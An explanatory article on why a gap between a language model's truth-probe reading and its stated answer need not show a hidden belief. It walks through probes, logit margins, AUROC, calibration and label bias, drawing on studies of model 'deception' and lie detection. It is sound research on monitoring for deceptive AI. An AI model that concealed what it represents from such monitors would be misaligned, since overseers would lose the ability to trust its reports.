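# Why a Gap Between a Language Model's Probe Reading and Its Stated Answer Need Not Show a Hidden Belief

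## What a probe reads, what a model states, and how the two are compared

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers have two ways to find out whether a model treats a statement as true. They can ask the model, or they can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict "true" or "false" using only the numbers the network computes while it processes the statement.

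The two methods can give different answers. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, use the question "Is Sting a police officer?" The model assigned a high probability to "yes", but a probe on the model's internal state rated "no" as more likely. "No" is correct, because Sting is a singer whose former band was called The Police.

Researchers observe *probe-output disagreement* when the probe's verdict on an item differs from the model's stated answer. A *divergence claim* is the stronger claim that the model states p while internally representing not-p as true. A *confound* is any factor other than conflicting belief that can produce probe-output disagreement. Liu and colleagues use "deception" for cases where the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong, but they call even this pattern "necessary but insufficient" for a model to believe one thing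 and choose to say another.

### Activations

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) uses the phrase "Mike Trout plays for the" to explain how a language model predicts what comes next. The model splits the phrase into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. A series of layers then updates these vectors. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's current vector and the vectors of the tokens before it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Here "Angels" might get the highest probability.

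These vectors are the model's *activations*, one for each layer and token position. OPT-6.7b, a Facebook model used in early probing work, has 32 layers, so a ten-token sentence produces 320 vectors of 4,096 numbers each.

A probe normally reads just one of the model's internal vectors, usually the one at the last token, because information only flows forward through the sentence. In "The earth is round", the vector at "The" contains nothing about "round", so it can't reflect a judgement on the whole statement. The choice of layer is less settled. Liu and colleagues read the final layer. *LUMOS* (2026), which traces facts from training data to model answers, compares the layers and keeps the one whose classifier scores best on a held-out development set.

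### Training a linear probe

The simplest and most common probe is linear. It computes

p = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the activation vector, w is a vector of weights of the same length, and b is a single constant. The product w·h means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in w and adding up the results. The function σ, the sigmoid, is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), and it squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If w·h + b comes to 0, then p is 0.5; if it comes to 2, p is about 0.88. Researchers read p as the probability that the statement is true.

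To train the probe, researchers collect statements that people have labelled true or false, run each one through the model, and record h. An optimiser then adjusts w and b so that p moves towards 1 on the true statements and towards 0 on the false ones. The standard penalty is −log p for a statement labelled true and −log(1 − p) for one labelled false, which penalises a confident mistake far more than an uncertain one. This training does not change the language model. The vector w defines a direction in activation space, and the probe's verdict depends only on how far h lies along that direction. If true and false statements separate along this direction, it is called a *truth direction*.

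The probe is trained to agree with human labels. Levinstein and Herrmann stress that training penalises only the probe, never the model, for the probabilities the probe reports, so a probe output of 0.95 need not mean that the model is in any sense 95 per cent sure. They compare the probe to someone who forecasts share prices well by reversing the predictions of an uncle who always gets the direction wrong. The forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, yet they are the opposite of his opinion.

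### Obtaining a stated answer

Researchers can let a model write its answer freely, but they often prefer the more controlled method of fixing two answer words in advance and comparing the probabilities the model gives them. Liu and colleagues did this with "true" and "false" on two of their three datasets, rescaling the two probabilities to sum to 1. If a model gives "true" a probability of 0.03 and "false" 0.01, with the rest spread over other words, the answer after rescaling is "true" with a probability of 0.75.

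Behind each probability is a raw score, the *logit*, and the difference between the logits for two answer words such as YES and NO is the *logit margin*. When the model must choose between the two, it answers YES if the margin is above zero. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, write the margin as

m = u·h

where h is now the activation at the end of the final layer, and u is the difference between the weight vectors the model attaches to the two words. This has the same form as the inside of the probe formula. The forced-choice answer is itself a linear reading of an activation, with a direction that came out of the model's general training and a constant stuck at zero. A researcher who compares a probe with an output is therefore often comparing two linear readings, one of which has had its direction and its constant fitted to the labels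 in question and one of which has not.

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) use two other ways to read an answer. They score a candidate answer by the probability that the model would generate it word by word, and by the probability of the word "True" when the prompt asks whether that candidate is correct. They warn that a model's output can change with the phrasing of the question and with the procedure that turns probabilities into text. A model may even write a wrong answer while giving a correct one a higher overall probability. "The model's stated answer" therefore always means its answer under a particular procedure.

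### Accuracy, AUROC and calibration

Accuracy is the share of items a method gets right. Computing it for a probe requires a cut-off, usually 0.5, above which p counts as "true".

Unlike accuracy, AUROC needs no cut-off. It is the probability that a score ranks a random true item above a random false one, so 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means that every false item ranks above every true one. For example, a probe might give two true statements 0.9 and 0.8, and two false statements 0.7 and 0.6. Both true statements rank above both false ones, so the AUROC is 1. But with a cut-off of 0.5 the probe classifies all four statements as true, and its accuracy is 50 per cent. Moving the cut-off to 0.75 raises its accuracy to 100 per cent. A paper that compares a probe's AUROC with a model's accuracy can therefore report a large gap even when the probe's scores and the model's answers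 carry exactly the same information.

Calibration is the match between stated probability and how often the answer is right. When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 70 per cent, about 70 per cent of them are correct. Calibration is separate from ranking. For example, *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) describes a risk model that puts patients in the right order but consistently overestimates how likely each is to fall ill. Similarly, a probe and an output can both rank statements well but give the same statement probabilities on opposite sides of 0.5 because one of them is badly calibrated.

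### Where the inference came from

Probes began as a general diagnostic for neural networks. The inference from a probe reading to hidden knowledge became prominent with Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. They wanted to find what models know, "distinct from what they say". They trained probes without truth labels, using the constraint that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the probes reached 71.2 per cent accuracy, against 67.2 per cent for the models' own outputs.

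The figure of 67.2 per cent includes a correction. The models tended to favour one answer word, so Burns and colleagues shifted the cut-off between the two words until half the answers fell on each side. Without that shift, the outputs scored 62.8 per cent, 8.4 points below the probes. The correction reduced the gap to 4 points, a real but modest advantage for the probes. Burns and colleagues did not test their method on models that were lying, and listed this among its limitations.

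Azaria and Mitchell (2023) made a bolder claim in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They began by arguing that a model that predicts text well should need some internal notion of whether a sentence is true, because this affects what is likely to follow. A text is likely to go on to say that "The sun orbits the Earth" is an old misconception, whereas it is more likely to move on to other planets after "The Earth orbits the sun". A classifier should then be able to extract that notion.

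Azaria and Mitchell built a set of 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. For each topic, they trained a probe on the other five and tested it on that one. The probe was a small neural network with three hidden layers, not a linear probe. At the best layer, it averaged 71 per cent accuracy on OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent on LLAMA2-7b. When they prompted OPT-6.7b with a few labelled examples and looked at the probabilities of "true" and "false", the model averaged about 54 per cent, barely above guessing. This 17-point gap is much larger than the one Burns and colleagues found, and it remained after Azaria and Mitchell corrected for the model's bias towards "true". But the comparison favoured the probe, which had learned from about five thousand labelled sentences, while the prompt contained three or five.

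Azaria and Mitchell concluded that a model might "know" that a sentence it has just produced is false, and they kept the quotation marks. Their own explanations of why a model would produce such a sentence involve no motive to mislead:

- A model commits to one token at a time, so once it has written "Pluto is the smallest" it has left itself few true ways to finish.
- A single false continuation can be more probable than any one of many true ones.
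- Models often sample at random from the probable next words, and a sample can be unlucky.

Two of Azaria and Mitchell's results affect how much can be inferred from a single verdict. On OPT-6.7b, a probe on the last layer averaged 64 per cent accuracy and a probe on the 20th averaged 71. The two must therefore have given different verdicts on at least 6 sentences in 100, although both read the same model processing the same text. On 245 sentences that the model had written itself, the best probe got only 64 per cent right with the usual cut-off of 0.5. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30 per cent of the sentences to choose a higher cut-off, about 0.88, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71 per cent. The new cut-off changed the verdict from "true" to "false" on every sentence the probe had scored between the two values, without any change in the language model.

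Both studies used models that are now several generations old, but researchers still make the claim. In 2025, Gekhman and colleagues found that in each of three models, a linear classifier on activations ranked correct answers above wrong ones more reliably than any output-based score they tried. The classifier's relative advantage averaged 40 per cent, ranging from 14 per cent for a Llama model to 57 per cent for a Gemma model. Villuri and colleagues, working with logic problems, found that most of the apparent hidden knowledge was already present in the logit margin, which can be measured without a probe.

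### The inference in four premises

Inferring a hidden belief from the two readings of "Is Sting a police officer?" requires four assumptions. If all four hold, the divergence claim follows for that item, but a confound that makes any one of them false is enough to undermine the inference.

1. *The probe tracks truth as the model represents it.* This fails if the probe has picked up something that merely accompanied the label "true" in its training statements, such as a grammatical form or how widely people repeat a claim. It also fails if the wording or difficulty of a question is enough to predict the label. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) asks of its own probe whether it reads "the model's state, or the question", and compares it with a predictor that sees only the question's text. A probe that has learned the wrong feature can do very well on test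 items from the same source, then collapse on a new dataset or on sentences containing "not".

2. *The probe does so on this item.* Accuracy is an average. A probe that is right on 83 per cent of statements is wrong on 17 in every 100, and a researcher who selects the items on which probe and output disagree will collect many of those errors. Noise breaks this premise, and so does uncertainty, since a p of 0.52 is hardly a verdict. An item unlike anything in the training set can break it too, even when the probe works well on familiar material.

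3. *The output reports the model's answer without distortion.* A badly set threshold breaks this one. If the logit margins as a group sit far above zero, the model answers YES to nearly everything, including statements that its margin correctly ranks as less likely to be true. The format of the answer can do similar damage, for instance when the model writes something that contains neither of the words the researcher is looking for.

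4. *The model uses what the probe reads.* Activations carry a great deal of information, and a classifier may extract some that plays no part in producing the model's answers. Liu and colleagues note that a successful probe does not show that the model uses the feature in question. If it doesn't, the probe has found a fact about the statement that is recoverable from the model's activations, and calling that fact the model's belief needs a further argument.

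## Disagreement produced by error and uncertainty

Suppose a model has exactly one belief about each statement, and the probe and the stated answer are two readings of that belief, each sometimes wrong. The readings will then differ on some statements, and their error rates largely determine how many.

### How often two imperfect readings differ

On a true-or-false question, two readings differ when exactly one of them is wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same wrong answer and so agree. If the error rates are e₁ and e₂, and the errors fall independently of each other, the expected disagreement is

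e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

With error rates of 10 and 8 per cent, the probability of disagreement is 0.1 × 0.92 + 0.08 × 0.9 = 0.164. The two readings therefore contradict each other on about one in six statements, even though each is right at least 90 per cent of the time and the model in this example has no hidden belief.

Subtracting the formula from 1 gives the expected agreement. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) used this quantity in *Beyond accuracy* to compare the mistakes of people with those of image-recognition networks. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), another study of vision models, calculates some values. Two independent observers who are each 95 per cent accurate agree on 90.5 per cent of items. If each is 71.9 per cent accurate, which is closer to what many probes achieve, they agree on only about 60 per cent of items and disagree on about 40 per cent.

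A probe's reading and the model's stated answer come from the same model, so their errors are unlikely to be independent. Their disagreement rate is e₁ + e₂ − 2b, where e₁ and e₂ are their error rates and b is the share of items on which both are wrong. If the probe is wrong on 10 per cent of items and the stated answer on 8 per cent, independent errors make b 0.8 per cent and disagreement 16.4 per cent. If the probe is wrong on every item the stated answer gets wrong, b rises to 8 per cent and disagreement falls to 2 per cent. If the two are never wrong on the same item, b is zero and disagreement rises to 18 per cent.

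Geirhos and colleagues summarise the overlap with a statistic called Cohen's kappa, κ. It is 0 when errors coincide as often as chance predicts, positive when they coincide more often and negative when they coincide less often. Rearranging its definition gives

observed disagreement = (1 − κ) × expected disagreement

so a κ of 0.5 would halve the 16.4 per cent to 8.2.

False beliefs are one source of positive κ. So far "error" has meant misreading the model's belief, but researchers score both readings against the truth. Suppose that the probe and the output still misread the model's belief on 10 and 8 per cent of statements, and that 20 per cent of the model's beliefs are false. Scored against the truth, the probe is now wrong on 26 per cent of statements and the output on 24.8 per cent. If those errors were independent, the two readings would disagree on about 38 per cent of statements,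 but they still disagree on only 16.4 per cent, as before, because both reflect the model's false beliefs. Two readings of a single belief would therefore disagree less often than chance predicts.

If a probe and the model's output differ in accuracy, they must disagree on some statements, even if their errors are strongly correlated. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that κ cannot be high between two classifiers whose accuracies differ substantially. If the probe is right on 90 per cent of statements and the output on 70 per cent, they must differ on at least 20 per cent.

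### When real divergences are rare

If a researcher treats each disagreement between the probe and the output as a sign of a hidden belief, the share of those signs that are correct depends on how common hidden beliefs are. Suppose, for illustration, that a model states p while representing not-p on 20 of 1,000 statements, and that its output matches its belief on the other 980. Suppose also that the probe's reading of the model is wrong 10 per cent of the time.

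The probe then flags 18 of the 20 real cases. It also misreads 98 of the 980 ordinary statements and flags those. Only 18 of the 116 flags are real, about 16 per cent, even though the probe is 90 per cent accurate. Changing the made-up inputs changes the answer a great deal:

| Real divergences in 1,000 | Probe error rate | Real cases flagged | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
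| 20 | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 20 | 1% | 19.8 | 9.8 | 67% |
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

The example favours the probe because it assumes that the output always reports the belief correctly on the ordinary statements. If the output also misreports the belief on 8 per cent of them, independently of the probe's errors, the false flags rise from 98 to about 161 and only 10 per cent of all flags are real.

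Researchers can get a better ratio by flagging only the cases where the probe is most confident. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which reproduces earlier work on detecting deception in Llama 3.3 70B, reports both AUROC and recall at a 1 per cent false-positive rate. The latter is the share of real cases a probe catches when its cut-off flags only 1 per cent of the ordinary ones. In the example above, that cut-off would produce about 10 false flags. If the probe still caught half of the 20 real cases, about half of its flags would be correct.

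### Sorting disagreements by confidence

These calculations treat each reading as simply right or wrong. Liu and colleagues also looked at how confident it was. They studied GPT2-XL and GPT-J, models with about 1.5 and 6 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts in training), on three sets of questions:

- BoolQ, yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine;
- SciQ, multiple-choice science questions, cut down to the right answer and one wrong one;
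- CREAK, true and false factual assertions written by crowdworkers.

For each set, they trained a linear probe on the training questions and compared its accuracy on unseen questions with that of the model's own answers, which they call queries. They also tried a weighted average of the probe's and the query's probabilities, and the table gives its accuracy where it beat the probe alone.

| Questions | Model | Query (%) | Probe (%) | Weighted average (%) |
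|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | GPT2-XL | 61.8 | 62.9 | no gain |
| BoolQ | GPT-J | 61.8 | 62.5 | 62.7 |
| SciQ | GPT2-XL | 76.1 | 78.8 | 79.7 |
| SciQ | GPT-J | 84.1 | 88.6 | 90.5 |
| CREAK | GPT2-XL | 51.1 | 63.5 | no gain |
| CREAK | GPT-J | 50.4 | 71.0 | 71.3 |

The probe was more accurate than the query in every comparison, by 0.7 to 20.6 points. But when the two disagreed on BoolQ and SciQ, the query was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. If the probe did better because the models were concealing what they knew, it should have been right in nearly all of these disagreements.

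The probes were also much better calibrated. GPT-J's queries were reasonably calibrated on SciQ but poorly on BoolQ and CREAK. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) provides a recent example of how poor calibration can produce disagreement. It studies an 8-billion-parameter model that states a probability with each forecast. When the model stated 0.75, it was right only 44 per cent of the time. A perfectly calibrated probe would average about 0.44 on those forecasts and so, at the usual cut-off, would tend to classify them as wrong. But a reading of 0.44 is close to chance, so it would not show a belief that the forecast is false. The study's actual probe had an average calibration error of 0.044, against 0.093 for the stated probabilities.

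Liu and colleagues sorted every question by whether each reading was confidently right, confidently wrong or uncertain, which gives nine combinations. They named three kinds of disagreement:

- *Confabulation*: the query is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. The probe may come out slightly more accurate here simply because its low confidence is appropriate.
- *Heterogeneity*: probe and query do well on different questions. The probe wins overall if it has the larger share, for instance when it is confidently right on many questions where the query is unsure.
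- *"Deception"*: the probe is confidently right and the query confidently wrong.

Most disagreements involved uncertainty on at least one side. Confident contradictions were rare on BoolQ and SciQ, and only CREAK had a significant number of "deception" cases. CREAK also had many cases in which the probe was wrong.

The CREAK result is weak evidence of concealment, because querying the model gave the right answer only about half the time. If a model's answers are random but highly confident, they will contradict a good probe on half of the statements that the probe gets confidently right, and all of those cases would count as "deception" under the definition. A badly placed answer threshold could have the same effect. Liu and colleagues thought that a better prompt would probably change the results, especially on CREAK.

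The weighted average gives more direct evidence that the two readings draw on partly different information. Liu and colleagues chose the weights using 500 validation questions from each dataset, and the combination beat the probe in four of the six cases. Adding the query's answers could not have helped if they were only a degraded copy of what the probe read. The gains were small on BoolQ and CREAK, and on SciQ they were 0.9 points for GPT2-XL and 1.9 for GPT-J. Liu and colleagues call the SciQ gains nearly as large as the probe's lead over the query, but in their table the gains are less than half that lead.

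### A trained probe against an untrained output

In all six comparisons, the probe was trained on the dataset's training questions, while the model was given no examples. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the probe's better accuracy and calibration unsurprising.

Labelled examples set the probe's direction and cut-off, but they may also teach it the task. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that probes predicted the correct result of a calculation with over 90 per cent accuracy, which suggested that the activations contain the right result even when the model gives a wrong one. But the activations also contain the numbers in the question, so the probes might have learned to do the arithmetic themselves. The paper concludes that its evidence does not fully justify the claim that the probes recover a clean representation of the correct answer.

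*Structured but Silent* (2026) compares a probe on the model Qwen 3 8B with the model's own answers on a task of classifying texts by the capabilities they call for, on three scales at once. The probe got 92.5 per cent right, while the model, given four examples in the prompt, got 59.7. A classifier trained with labels but given only the words in the texts reached 83.3 per cent. Training on labels, without any access to activations, could therefore account for about 24 of the 33 points between the probe and the model's answers. On a harder set with misleading wording, however, the word classifier got only 38.6 per cent and the probe 62.3, so the probe was using more than vocabulary.

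A fairer test gives the output the same labels as the probe, usually by fine-tuning, which continues training the model's own weights. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT2-XL. The original probe scored 1.7 points higher than the fine-tuned model on BoolQ, but the fine-tuned model scored 6.9 points higher on SciQ and 4.0 points higher on CREAK, where the output had trailed the probe by 12.4 points before fine-tuning.

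In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison on larger models, versions of LLaMA-2 and Mistral. They trained a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same set of about 20,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. The fine-tuned model, which was asked in words whether the answer was correct, did better than the probe, especially on open-ended questions. About 1,000 graded answers were almost as useful as the full set.

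*Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes* (2025) reports that probes outperformed models fine-tuned on the same number of examples, both in judging text quality and in common-sense reasoning, at every model size tested. According to the paper, fine-tuning should overtake the probes if labels are plentiful, because it is more flexible. When a probe trained on a few thousand labels is more accurate than a fine-tuned model's answers, the reason may therefore just be that the probe learns better from a small training set.

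Fine-tuning also changes the model, so a good score afterwards shows what the output can learn but not what the original model represented. Putting worked examples in the prompt avoids this problem, but the results are mixed. Villuri and colleagues found that four examples raised a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 50 to about 82 per cent on their logic problems, mostly by recentring its answer threshold. Their probe scored about 90, so the gap shrank from 40 points to 8. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, gave a GPT-4o model between 1 and 32 labelled examples in its prompt and saw no benefit. More examples tended to make its answers worse on detecting harassment and violence.

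### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which were already small and old in 2023, using linear probes and a single prompt template for each experiment. They warned that the mix of disagreements might differ on other datasets. Several recent studies repeat parts of the comparison, but no study appears to have repeated the nine-way sorting on a model from 2025 or 2026, so the finding that most disagreements involve uncertainty rests on those two older models.

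*The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models with up to 14 billion parameters. On standard question answering, the probes performed only as well as the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether an answer is correct, but they did much better on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. As in 2023, the size of the gap depended heavily on the dataset. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple factual statements also gave calibrated probabilities for question answering on Llama-3.1-8B.

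Tillman and Mossing, who work at OpenAI, found that asking GPT-4o directly was a strong baseline, but that probes could beat it given enough labelled data. Combining the two readings added little to the better one, unlike in Liu and colleagues' experiment on SciQ. The probes were substantially better at spotting GPT-4o's wrong answers to SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for it. Tillman and Mossing scored the output by the AUROC of its logit margin, so a badly placed threshold cannot explain that lead. The probes' training on labelled data might explain it. Tillman and Mossing also think they probably underestimated the output, because they put little work into the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering.

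Gekhman and colleagues guard better against the possibility that the probe learned the answers from its labels. Their questions ask for hard-to-guess facts, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, and they kept the facts in the test questions out of the training data. The probe could therefore learn from other people's marriages what a correct answer looks like in the activations, but not whom a person in the test questions married. They also ranked answers only within a single question, so shifting the cut-off could not affect the result. The probe outperformed the output scores in all 12 combinations of model and type of fact, although only the probe was trained on labelled answers.

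One of their examples shows how uncertain such a probe can be. The question is which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. When asked to verify candidate answers, Gemma 2 9B gave "True" a probability of 0.980 for both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group". The probe ranked the two correct candidates above all four wrong ones, a perfect score. But its highest probability, for "Volvo Buses", was 0.465, so with the usual cut-off of 0.5 it would have rejected all six candidates.

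## How the answer format can hide a correct judgement

Random errors make a probe and a stated answer disagree occasionally, in both directions. A fault in the answer format can instead make the model answer YES to almost everything, so an accurate probe contradicts it on nearly every false statement. The correct judgement may still be present in the output scores from which the model's answer is chosen, even though the pattern can look like systematic concealment.

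### From activation to answer

Suppose a researcher asks a model whether a conclusion follows from some premises, and tells it to answer YES or NO. Information can be lost at three steps:

1. *From activation to margin.* The logit margin, m = u·h, reduces the thousand or more numbers of the last-layer activation to one. If valid and invalid conclusions differ along some other direction, a probe can separate them and the margin cannot.
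2. *From margin to choice.* Only the sign of the margin counts, so margins of 0.1 and 6 both give YES.
3. *From choice to text.* A model that writes freely picks from its whole vocabulary, so its reply may contain neither word.

A later step cannot recover information that an earlier step lost. With enough training data, a linear probe on h should therefore predict validity at least as well as the margin does, and the margin should predict it at least as well as the answer does.

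The step from margin to choice can do the most damage. Here are six conclusions with invented margins:

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Margin | Answer, threshold at 0 | Answer, threshold at 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 6 | YES | YES |
| B | yes | 5 | YES | YES |
| C | no | 4 | YES | YES |
| D | yes | 3 | YES | YES |
| E | no | 2 | YES | NO |
| F | no | 1 | YES | NO |

With the threshold at zero, the model answers YES to all six conclusions and is right about three. But its margins rank the conclusions well. In eight of the nine possible pairs of a valid and an invalid conclusion, the valid one has the higher margin, so the AUROC is 0.89. Moving the threshold to 2.5 raises accuracy from 50 to 83 per cent without changing the model.

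The *threshold offset* is the average margin divided by the standard deviation of the margins. Here it is 3.5 / 1.7, or about 2 standard deviations. When half the conclusions are valid, the offset would ideally be near zero.

Conclusion E shows how an offset can look like a hidden belief. Its margin of 2 corresponds to an 88 per cent probability of YES. If a probe correctly classifies E as invalid with high confidence, the two readings together fit what Liu and colleagues call "deception". But the model gives E a lower margin than every valid conclusion, so the margins distinguish E from the valid conclusions just as the probe does.

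### A model that always answers YES

Villuri and colleagues found an extreme case in Qwen3-0.6B. They took 600 logic problems, built from 30 proof structures in 20 subject areas, and gave each one a valid and an invalid conclusion, for a total of 1,200 trials with known correct answers. The two conclusions differed by a single edit, usually adding or removing a negation.

The model answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was 50 per cent. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions that the researchers generated by fixed rules. Changing the order of the options did not change its answers. When the researchers negated the question, which reversed every correct answer, accuracy fell to 38 per cent. The model now answered NO 40 times, but 32 of those were on invalid conclusions, where NO was now wrong. Its NOs still depended on whether the conclusion followed, and it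 seems to have overlooked the negation.

Villuri and colleagues then trained a linear probe on all but one of the 30 proof structures and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each structure. The probe's AUROC was 0.964 and its accuracy was 89.8 per cent, although some of that signal came from how plausible a conclusion sounded without its premises. Comparing these figures with the model's 50 per cent would suggest that the model had a lot of hidden knowledge.

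The logit margin, which needs no training, had an AUROC of 0.887, so most of what the probe could detect had reached the model's output scores. But all 1,200 margins were positive, with an offset of 4.6 standard deviations, so the model never came close to answering NO.

### Moving the threshold

If the threshold is the main fault, changing it alone should correct most of the wrong answers. Villuri and colleagues fitted a new threshold on 29 structures and applied it to the one left out. The new threshold was about 2.93, and accuracy rose from 50 to 81 per cent.

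Placing the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required no labelled examples, but it required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. The similar correction that Burns and colleagues made also required this. On a set where 90 per cent of the conclusions were valid, a median threshold would still reject half of the set, and so give the wrong answer on at least 40 per cent of it.

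The four worked examples that raised this model's accuracy to about 82 per cent worked in much the same way. Villuri and colleagues measured the margins on the same 1,120 trials with and without them:

| Measure | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold offset (standard deviations) | +4.64 | +0.01 |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples barely improved the ranking, so they cannot have taught the model much logic. They did change the order somewhat, since the correlation between the two sets of ranks was 0.79.

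Letting the model reason in writing for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy further, to 90.2 per cent. No threshold on the original margins would reach that accuracy, so the reasoning probably added computation. A probe that matches the model's answers after reasoning, as this one nearly did, could still differ from the model's immediate answers.

The offset was already there before developers trained the models on human approval, which might otherwise have explained it by making them too agreeable. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B, trained only on general text prediction, had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time. The base version of the 4-billion-parameter model was already close to centred, at −0.2. The bias towards YES in these models is therefore not evidence that later training taught them to hide a judgement.

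### Different prompts and larger models

A result from a single prompt could be a fluke, so Villuri and colleagues tested five models from three families with three phrasings of the question, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options. This gave 120 configurations, 90 of which used meaningful labels, such as YES and NO.

Across those 90, accuracy fell as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance, however well the margin ranked the conclusions. Within each model, the AUROC of that ranking varied only between an eighth and a half as much as accuracy did. A researcher who tried only one phrasing could therefore find a large gap between probe and answer, even if another phrasing of the same question produced almost none.

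A threshold fitted to one phrasing may not suit another. Applying one phrasing's threshold to another gave an accuracy of 77 to 83 per cent when their offsets were similar, but 63 to 75 per cent when the offsets differed by two standard deviations.

The other 30 configurations used arbitrary symbols, for example "B" for a conclusion that follows and "A" for one that does not. In these, the margins of larger models could be reversed. With one order of the options, the 4-billion-parameter model's AUROC was 0.03, so it ranked nearly every invalid conclusion above nearly every valid one. Even the best threshold gave only about 50 per cent accuracy. But the judgement was intact, and swapping the two letters would have turned 0.03 into 0.97. The model had failed to connect the letters to their assigned meanings. Such answers could contradict an accurate probe's readings on almost every item.

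Larger models also exposed a failure at the last step, from choice to text:

| Measure | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when writing freely | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy when limited to YES or NO | 50.0% | 92.3% | 94.3% |
| AUROC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |

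The 8-billion-parameter model looks worse than the 4-billion one only when it writes freely. In 113 of its 1,200 replies it used neither YES nor NO, and the researchers scored these as wrong. It answered correctly in 93.7 per cent of the rest. Comparing a probe with the freely written answers would show a gap of more than ten points, mostly because of the replies without a YES or NO.

### Miscalibration, misalignment and absence

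Comparing the probe with the margin helps to show why a model's answers are no better than chance. Villuri and colleagues distinguish three cases:

| Case | Margin | Probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibration | ranks well | ranks well | a new threshold, or worked examples |
| Misalignment | near chance | ranks well | access to the activations |
| Absence | near chance | near chance | neither |

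Only misalignment resembles a judgement that the output conceals. The logic task was mostly miscalibration, with a smaller element of misalignment.

To test whether the method could also identify cases where the information was absent, they gave Qwen3-0.6B descriptions of an ant moving around a grid and asked whether the ant ended at a stated position. The model again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the margin's AUROC was 0.54 and the probe's was 0.58. They classify this as absence, meaning that a linear probe found almost no information about the correct answer, though a more complex classifier might find more. On paths of two or three moves, the margin reached 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the activations held some information that the output had lost.

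The inverted margins do not fit this scheme. The output in that case contained an excellent ranking with the wrong sign, which a researcher would notice only by checking for an AUROC far below 0.5.

### Label bias in other studies

Researchers knew that models favour some answer words well before they began comparing outputs with probes. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured answers that were frequent in the prompt's examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. The researchers estimated this bias by giving the model an input with no content, then adjusted the scores so that the model favoured no answer on that input. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) showed that different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. It proposed dividing an answer's probability after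 the question by its probability after a short, generic prompt from the same domain.

The content-free correction does not always work. When Villuri and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-0.6B on logic problems, it raised accuracy only to 55.9 per cent, and the estimated bias varied by two standard deviations depending on which empty input they used. The model's bias towards YES apparently depended on the input containing a real problem.

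Nor do all models favour YES:

- Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found a bias towards "no", whether "no" expressed agreement or disagreement. In English, replacing neutral A/B options with yes or no increased the answers equivalent to "no" by between 31 and 203 per cent.
- *RBCorr* (2026) also reports a moderate bias towards "No" on yes-or-no questions, with larger and instruction-tuned models generally less biased.
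- *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) found a bias towards "Yes" on ordinary propositional logic but towards "No" on claims about what is necessarily true.

These biases persist in newer models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found extreme preferences, some for yes and others for no, in current instruction-tuned and reasoning models. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested ten frontier models on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. A yes-or-no answer combines a verdict, a particular word and a position in the list of options, and the experiment varied these separately. The largest apparent biases came almost entirely from the word or the position. These results don't show what a probe would find inside those models, but they do show that a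 model's size is no reason to skip checking for such biases.

### Gaps that a threshold cannot explain

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so the choice of threshold cannot explain a probe's lead in AUROC. On the logic problems, Villuri and colleagues measured a lead of 0.076 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 0.010 for the 4-billion model and 0.008 for the 8-billion model. The last two are small, and the confidence interval for the 8-billion model starts just above zero. The lead on the short grid paths was larger, at 0.118, so the small leads on the logic problems may not carry over to other tasks.

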